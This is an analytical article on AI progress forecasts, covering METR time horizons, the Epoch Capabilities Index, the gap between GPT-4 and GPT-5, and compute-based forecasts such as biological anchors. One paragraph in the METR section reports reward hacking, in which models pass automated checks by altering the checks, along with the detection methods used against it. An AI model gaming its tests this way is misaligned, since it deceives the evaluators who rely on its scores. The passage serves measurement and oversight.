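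METR has responded by building longer tasks, as in the November update, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A set of month-long tasks would need about five times as many hours.

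Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans affect the time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these estimates and for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

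An error of 2.3 times equals 1.2 doublings, which would move the predicted date for month-long tasks by only about five months at the 131-day rate. The error would matter more if it grew with task length. This could happen if METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, making those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

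Models also sometimes pass the automatic check without doing the task, for example by altering the check itself. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches the runs for signs of it using language models, keywords and its own staff, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR finalises the scores. Detection becomes harder as models get better at finding loopholes. In June 2026 METR could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Metavert describes this as a case of a model cheating.

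### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and scored automatically, so they leave out most of the messier parts of a job. An employee often has to work out what her manager wants, remember a conversation from last month and deal with colleagues who disagree, and no program can check whether she did these things well.

METR accepts the point and gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do every job with an eight-hour day:

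- The people it times are new to each task, so its eight-hour tasks are closer to eight hours of work by a new hire or freelancer than by someone who knows the project. For the same reason, METR thinks its human times are probably too long compared with those of an expert in her own job.
- Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.
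- Most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. METR's own studies found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

In its November update, METR tried to measure some of this missing work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), based on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 is now rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

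In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is large enough to undermine forecasts based on the horizon. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By his numbers, the internal 80% horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

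Part of the gap probably comes from his extrapolation. He estimated the 80% horizon of the best model from its ECI score and got 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. Extending Opus 4.6's one hour at 131 days per doubling gives only about three hours for that date. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure, so better extrapolation would shrink the gap but not close it. Naam discusses another objection, that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give to AI are too vague or too flawed for anyone to finish, no model can reach 80% success on them at any length.

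Even if Naam's 33-fold gap is right, how much it changes the forecast depends on whether real-work horizons grow as fast as METR's. If they do, the gap is about five doublings, and real work would lag the tests by about 22 months at the 131-day rate. But Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the lag would keep growing and could reach decades. The data cover only four months at one company, but there is little other direct evidence of the growth rate on real tasks.

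### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers more subjects than METR's tasks do, because Epoch AI builds it from dozens of existing benchmarks. Averaging their scores would not work. Developers have not tested every model on every benchmark, and the early models took tests that are now far too easy. Epoch AI therefore treats benchmarks like exams of different difficulty and estimates how hard each exam is at the same time as how good each model is. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

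score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, with a = 0.1 for both.

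| Model's capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 140 | 88% | 27% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 160 | 98% | 73% |

The two best models score almost the same on the easy benchmark but further apart on the hard one. Epoch AI uses the scores of models that have taken both to estimate how much harder the second benchmark is, so it can compare a model that took only the easy one with a model that took only the hard one. Its index has no maximum as long as someone keeps writing harder benchmarks.

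The formula doesn't determine where zero falls or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets both by giving the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. On this scale, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The best score at the end of 2025 was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, followed by 152.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 152.0 for GPT-5.2.

In spring 2026 outside analysts estimated a score of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview by converting Anthropic's scores from its own version of the index. Todd thinks this is slightly too high. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

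### The acceleration since 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new best, and the best fit put the break in April 2024. Before then the best score rose by 8.3 points a year, and afterwards by 15.5, or 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, with the best-fitting break in October 2024.

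Two lines fit the index better than one in 80% to 90% of random resamplings of the data, depending on how heavily the test penalises the extra line. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of a sudden break, because Epoch AI did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually. The year before the break was also unusually slow. GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, scored only 1.5 points more than the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Gemini 3 Pro then beat GPT-4 Turbo by 27 points within 20 months.

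Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. But reasoning models arrived in September 2024, after Epoch AI's 90% interval for the break ends (August 2024). The October date from METR's data fits this explanation better.

The speed-up may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it in three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark on which models work without external tools, but Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up there.

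If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the fast trend may not last. Developers could quickly multiply the compute they used for it while it was a small part of their budgets, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the budgets do. The horizon might then go back to doubling every seven months. A reader who expects this can use the last column of the working-month table, or a date between the last two columns if she thinks the fast trend will last another year.

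Progress could also speed up further. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that carry over to longer tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers faster. He thought the first two most likely. METR's later assessment of Anthropic makes the last explanation more plausible, though its estimate that the pace had doubled had a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

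Many people expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without AI researchers. They argue that a model that can plan a task lasting several weeks and correct its own mistakes should need few new skills for one lasting several months. One reader of Todd's article had come to doubt this over the previous six months. A junior developer who can build a major feature over several weeks cannot necessarily lead a project of a million lines of code, which takes a senior developer's skills. If longer tasks require new skills at each stage, the next doubling will not necessarily be easier than the last.

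In its original work on models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without a slowdown in the data, the curve's ceiling is as hard to locate as the ceiling for reinforcement learning. These findings favor an exponential for the years already measured, but they do not rule out a slowdown in 2027.

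### Human level on these scales

No score on either measure marks human-level AI. The ECI compares models with one another, and the distances between their scores are hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. He would apply the same objection to any claim that AI is improving exponentially or has stalled. The objection also limits what can be concluded from the change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

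A time horizon avoids part of this problem because people understand hours, but nobody has shown which horizon an AI needs to replace an employee. Forecasters like a one-month horizon because companies give staff projects of about that length. But a call-centre worker's tasks take minutes and a surgeon's operations take hours, while a chief executive may have to wait five years to learn whether a decision was right. If task length were all that mattered, a model with a 12-hour horizon could already do the first two jobs, but a surgeon also needs hands and 99.9% reliability, and METR's 50% figure measures neither.

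Direct tests on real jobs might eventually reveal the right threshold. In November 2026 Hong gave six models real work from Epoch AI's staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A forecaster who concludes from such results that a month is too short could choose a working year instead. That would require another 3.6 doublings and delay her forecast date by about 15 months at the rate since 2023, or 23 months at the rate since 2019.

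## What was promised of GPT-4's successor and what arrived

In March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model "kind of sucks" compared with where OpenAI needed to be. He expected the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4 to "be the same that was between 4 and 3", as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4* (2024). His forecast is easier to check than most of the many predictions that GPT-4's successor would be far more capable, because it gives the size of the jump.

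Altman's later predictions were vaguer. At Stanford University that spring, he said that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT-4" and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is the dumbest AI model*. In June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, he said he expected "a significant leap forward". He had in mind that GPT-4 couldn't reason much and sometimes made mistakes that a six-year-old would never make, according to Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 will be a 'significant leap forward' says Sam Altman*. The same month, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and said she expected the next generation to reach doctoral level on specific tasks.

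Others had doubts, including Bill Gates, who had told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that he thought GPT technology had reached a plateau. The forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* argued that unless GPT-5 could itself do research, shortages of land and energy and the time it takes to build data centres would hold back the growth of later training runs, and most further gains would come from better software.

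### Ways to check the claim

Altman did not say how to measure the difference between two models, and the choice of measure makes his claim easier or harder to satisfy.

| Choice | Easier for GPT-5 | Harder for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to compare it with | GPT-4, as released in March 2023 | o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model just before GPT-5 |
| When to compare | After later updates | On the day of release |
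| What to compare | Benchmark scores | Usefulness at work |

Altman compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, so GPT-4 is the baseline for judging his claim, although most people who tried GPT-5 in August 2025 compared it with whatever they had been using the week before. His wording leaves open whether the time between models matters. OpenAI took about 33 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so two jumps of equal size would mean that progress had become slightly faster.

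### From Orion to GPT-5

OpenAI's next models improved on GPT-4 only slowly. GPT-4o, released 14 months after the original GPT-4, scored 2.6 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tried the next large model, code-named Orion, found it a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Journalists then wrote headlines saying that scaling was dead.

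OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, training the model took more machines than any one of the company's clusters had, so the company used several clusters at once. Users paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, ten to fifteen times the price of GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic, and he called this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

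GPT-4.5 may have disappointed people and still been as good as its compute should have made it. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then predicted how much GPT-4.5 would gain from having ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or slightly better. The test is rough because it applies one company's trend to another company's models, but it suggests that forecasters who thought a tenfold increase would feel revolutionary expected too much of scaling.

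By then OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. The full o1 followed in December and scored five points higher on the ECI than GPT-4.5, which came out two months later. That same month, December, OpenAI also demonstrated o3, whose results in mathematics, science and programming were far better than people had expected. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 for the name GPT-5 but decided that none of them was good enough.

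OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In ChatGPT, it combined a fast model and a reasoning model with a router that chose between them based on the question.

### The reception

Much of the press treated GPT-5 as a failure. New Scientist reported "modest gains", the New Yorker raised the possibility that AI might not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects these reactions and argues that they are wrong, but it blames OpenAI for some of them. The company withdrew all its older models without warning (a decision it quickly reversed), the launch had technical bugs, and users could not tell which model was answering them. Altman had also said that the new model scared him and compared it to having an adviser with a doctorate in any subject.

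Some specialists were unimpressed too. Wildeford reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician who tests models, noticed no real improvement in mathematical work, and that the forecaster Jesse Richardson found GPT-5 poor at forecasting elections. Wildeford called GPT-5 incremental but exactly on trend. He had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. His median forecast for AGI stayed at 2033.

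Most of the praise came from people who build products on the model. Customers quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) called it the smartest model they had used, though OpenAI chose whom to quote. Altman told journalists that business demand had doubled since the release. Wildeford thought ordinary users, about 98% of whom paid nothing for ChatGPT, benefited most. They now got a faster model that made fewer false statements, and no longer had to know the difference between "4o" and "o4".

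OpenAI's results help explain why people disagreed. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with two models from April 2025: GPT-4.1, which answers without reasoning at length, and o3, which does reason.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% |
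| Customer service for an airline | 56.0% | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Customer service for a telephone company | 34.0% | 58.2% | 96.7% |
| False statements on FActScore (lower is better) | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

People who had used only models like GPT-4.1 would have seen a large jump in mathematics with GPT-5, while daily users of o3 would have seen almost the same mathematics, slightly worse airline customer service and far fewer invented facts. Critics who judged GPT-5 by the hardest problems it could solve were looking at the rows that had changed least since o3. Free users did not necessarily get the results in the last column, because their version seemed to think only briefly and they were moved to a smaller model after a certain amount of use.

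### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4

Epoch AI could not use the same tests to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4 as it used to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3. GPT-3 scored close to zero on the hard tests, and models before GPT-5 had already saturated the easy ones. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, so a later model could gain at most 14 points. New Scientist had relied on MMLU and on the programming test HumanEval, where GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%, according to Obsolete. HumanEval left at most 33 points to gain after GPT-4, so neither test had room for a second jump as large as the first.

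Epoch AI therefore picked a separate set of benchmarks for each step. It chose tests that people in AI often cited at the time and that the earlier model did poorly on, then measured the gain in percentage points. Both steps brought large gains. This is good evidence that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4, but weak evidence of which jump was larger, because a low score for the old model always leaves plenty of room for the new one to improve. Epoch AI calls its approach naive. It acknowledges that the choice of benchmarks is subjective and that going from 90% to 95% can be harder than going from 50% to 55%. On three of the tests it had no score for the original GPT-4, so it used the score of an updated version from June 2023 or April 2024, which probably understates the gain.

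METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, avoids the problem because it covers all three models. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's (about 5.2 doublings), and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's (about 4.6 doublings). The table also repeats the calculation with METR's revised figures from January 2026, which put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 3.6 hours.

| Step | Increase | Doublings | Months | Days per doubling |
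|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, original figures | 36 times | 5.2 | 33 | 197 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, original figures | 25 times | 4.6 | 29 | 189 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, revised | 23 times | 4.5 | 33 | 225 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, revised | 62 times | 5.9 | 29 | 147 |

On the original figures, GPT-5's jump was slightly smaller than GPT-4's but came slightly faster. The revised figures make GPT-5's jump the larger one, although they still use the original figure of nine seconds for GPT-3. They may overstate GPT-5's gain, because part of it came from crossing the range between two and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for AI. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's original range for GPT-5 was one hour to 4.5 hours, so the increase could be anywhere from 11 to 50 times. Time horizons therefore can't establish which jump was larger, but they fit well with Altman's prediction that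 the two would be about the same size.

Most users were more familiar with the jump to GPT-4 from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, roughly eight times GPT-3.5's 36 seconds. This was a much smaller increase than GPT-5 brought over GPT-4. GPT-5 also made the larger gain on the ECI, where Epoch AI scores different versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo between 113 and 118, GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150. Obsolete concludes that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 astonished people and GPT-5 did not.

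### Scores on a scale that ends at human level

Unlike the ECI and the time horizon, *A Definition of AGI* sets a score for human level, because it compares AI with a well-educated adult on the abilities that intelligence tests measure in people. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on a century of test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities. A model can earn up to ten points for each of ten abilities. Gary Marcus, the sceptic whose forecasts appeared earlier, is a co-author, as are researchers who expect rapid progress.

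| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Altman said in Aspen that GPT-5 would repair GPT-4's weakness in reasoning, and the rise in the reasoning score from zero to seven supports him. Other results are less impressive. A third of the 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, which make a chatbot more versatile but do not help it with a legal contract. The score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero, so GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at retaining what it had learnt once a conversation ended.

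The totals depend on giving each ability equal weight. *A Definition of AGI* does this to reward breadth, but Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does not require it. On knowledge, writing and mathematics alone, GPT-4 would score 60% and GPT-5 97%. On the two kinds of long-term memory, working memory and speed alone, they would score about 23% and 28%. Adding the points also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Multiplying the ten scores, as in a geometric mean, would give both models zero because of long-term memory.

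*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that, although psychologists developed the theory independently of debates about AI, the people who adapted the tests to machines and chose the weights made decisions about AI and should disclose them. It also says it is unclear whether a model that does well only when prompted should count. These points cast little doubt on GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4, since GPT-5 scored at least as high on every ability. But its 57% score does not establish that it is "more than halfway to AGI", because nothing guarantees that the remaining 43 points will take as much work as the first 57. Without a score for GPT-3, the results also cannot be used to test Altman's comparison of the two jumps.

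### Less compute than GPT-4.5

Most people who forecast a large jump expected OpenAI to get it by making the model bigger. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though outsiders have only indirect evidence for this.

Prices support the estimate. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million tokens of input for GPT-5 and $10 for output, a sixtieth and a fifteenth of GPT-4.5's prices, so GPT-5 is almost certainly a much smaller model. Wildeford also judged that GPT-5 responded too quickly to be built on GPT-4.5, and guessed that it was built on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. He added that a run with ten times GPT-4.5's compute would have needed a data centre that OpenAI had not finished. But a developer can use a lot of compute on a small model by training it for long enough, and a company can set prices below cost, so the evidence about GPT-5's size is stronger than the evidence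 about its training compute.

The term is also ambiguous. As Epoch AI points out, a developer might use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the large model's training should count towards the smaller one's total.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was in a hurry. Many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding. Reinforcement learning gave better returns than more pretraining, but it required many experiments and specially prepared problems, and both took longer with a large model. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and released the result later, but it chose to improve a smaller model as much as it could by August. OpenAI put the savings into research, and its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about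 $9 billion in 2025.

Other companies did this too. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. Companies did train much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat the smaller ones.

The ECI gives a rough estimate of how much each approach contributed. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored 11.4 points more than GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute. So at least half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from something other than a larger training run, mainly reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of improvements in data and methods.

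On the same numbers, a forecaster could have been right about GPT-5 for the wrong reason. Suppose that in 2024 she had expected a hundredfold increase in compute, like those of earlier generations, and had somehow known that each tenfold increase was worth 11.4 points. She would have predicted a score of 149 for GPT-5, which scored 150, even though OpenAI never trained it with the hundredfold increase she expected. The match is partly luck, since the uncertainty in GPT-4's score alone could move her prediction by about five points either way and would also change the value of each tenfold increase.

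Compute for reinforcement learning can grow quickly only while it is a small share of a developer's budget. Epoch AI cites an estimate that it was growing tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 did not expect that pace to last much more than another year. It therefore predicted that GPT-6's training run would be far larger than GPT-5's and probably larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run, which matches the prediction.

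### A large gain in small steps

OpenAI released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. In between, it released little that the public noticed until ChatGPT, near the end of that period. After GPT-4, competition pushed companies to release each improvement almost as soon as it was ready. The table gives the ECI scores of OpenAI's main models up to GPT-5. It omits GPT-4.5, which scored lower than the earlier o1.

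| Model | Release | ECI score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.8 | 7.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

GPT-5 added only the last three of the 24 points that separate it from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4o and August 2025, GPT-5 would have gained 21 points over its predecessor, and few people would have called that modest. OpenAI also gave the GPT-5 name to one of the smaller improvements. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5 because it introduced a new kind of model. According to Obsolete, o3 would have seemed more worthy of the name when OpenAI announced it in December 2024.

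Obsolete adds that most of the progress came in programming and mathematics, where people outside those fields could hardly see it. Many had also forgotten how limited GPT-4 was. It could take in at most 33,000 tokens at a time, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5. A million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5 is 74.9%, but it leaves out 23 of the 500 problems, which would not run on OpenAI's machines.

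A steady series of small steps is still evidence against forecasts of very fast progress in 2025. At the start of that year Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw reasonable arguments for such progress, with a time horizon of perhaps eight hours by August. He thought larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning might produce this progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that both had happened but had not led to "any very large jumps". The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and even this speed-up might have been a one-off gain when o3 came out.

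He therefore lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. A reader asked whether he was making too much of one model that OpenAI might have built to be cheap. He replied that most of the update came from the rest of the year, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it down. Wildeford drew a similar conclusion. He argued that if companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly and get proportionate results, GPT-5 should have been a much bigger advance than it was.

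Greenblatt's argument is consistent with Epoch AI's comparison, because a model can become 24 points better than its predecessor of 29 months earlier through a series of small steps. Those small steps are evidence against the idea that a new generation brings a sudden leap, which had led some people to treat the release of GPT-5 as a test of whether AGI was near.

### The GPT-6 series

Altman had also said at Stanford that GPT-6 would be a lot smarter than GPT-5. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI score of 166, the highest of any model at the time. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. The gain works out to about 15 points a year, compared with about 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The gain over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was again small, from 162 to 166. GPT-6 Astra set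 a record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

The score was also close to what a linear trend would have predicted. Using data from 1 September 2026, two days before the release, Epoch AI fitted a line to the reasoning models that had set record scores. Those models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models that did not reason. The line reaches 165.3 on GPT-6 Astra's release date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. So despite its new name and OpenAI's largest training run, the model was not noticeably off the existing trend, although progress might have fallen below that trend without the run.

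OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it scores five points above GPT-6 Astra on that firm's index of benchmarks, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model released with it, matched GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. Globaia, which charts the ECI, has since put the best model from any company at 174, compared with its figure of 122 for GPT-4.

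Results on practical work have improved too, though they are harder to compare with GPT-4's. In OpenAI's tests of computer use, GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. On almost every benchmark that can still distinguish the models, OpenAI had by late 2026 exceeded the gain over GPT-4 that Altman promised. But in Hong's test on real work, even GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

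## Dates derived from training compute

Some forecasters derive their dates from training compute because benchmark trends don't show how far AI is from matching people. They estimate how much compute it would take to train human-level AI and project how much developers will have each year. Their forecast date is the first year in which developers would have enough.

The usual unit is effective compute, which counts a method twice as efficient as twice the compute. The amount available is the money spent on the largest training run, times the operations a dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. If this product grows by a constant factor g each year, then

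years to go = log(compute needed / compute available now) / log(g)

Large errors in the estimate of compute needed have little effect on the forecast date. If compute grows tenfold a year, an estimate ten times too high makes the date only one year later. An error in the growth rate, g, matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. A developer ten orders of magnitude short of the compute needed would wait 10 years at tenfold annual growth and 25 years at 2.5-fold growth.

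### Cotra's biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) became the best-known forecast based on training compute, although she had asked people not to share its main graphs on social media because the report might contain errors.

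Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to estimate how much computation it took to produce the brain. She called these estimates biological anchors and gave each a weight. The table follows Epoch AI's summary, and all figures assume 2020 algorithms.

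| Anchor | Training compute matches | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from brief lessons | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network with lessons of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
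| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network with lessons of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ operations over the several hundred million years since the first neurons averages a few thousand per second for each animal.

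The three neural-network anchors assume a model that does about as many operations per second of experience as a brain. They differ in the effective horizon length, Cotra's term for how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This takes less than a second for a model that predicts the next word, but might take a year for one learning to run a company. Longer horizons require more training compute, and Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

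She then projected how much compute developers could afford. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years and level off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. She expected faster growth before then.

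The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance of arrival by the early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by the later dates, because researchers would probably find approaches that did not depend on scaling up 2020 methods.

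Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moves her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, which changes what the forecast is about. She had also come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected, though only the faster progress is news about the speed of AI.

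### Brains and training runs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason why the computation done by a brain, let alone by all animals over the course of evolution, should indicate how much a developer needs to build human-level AI. He also expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

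Scott Alexander defends part of the approach in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle, and the forecast barely changes if the others are left out.

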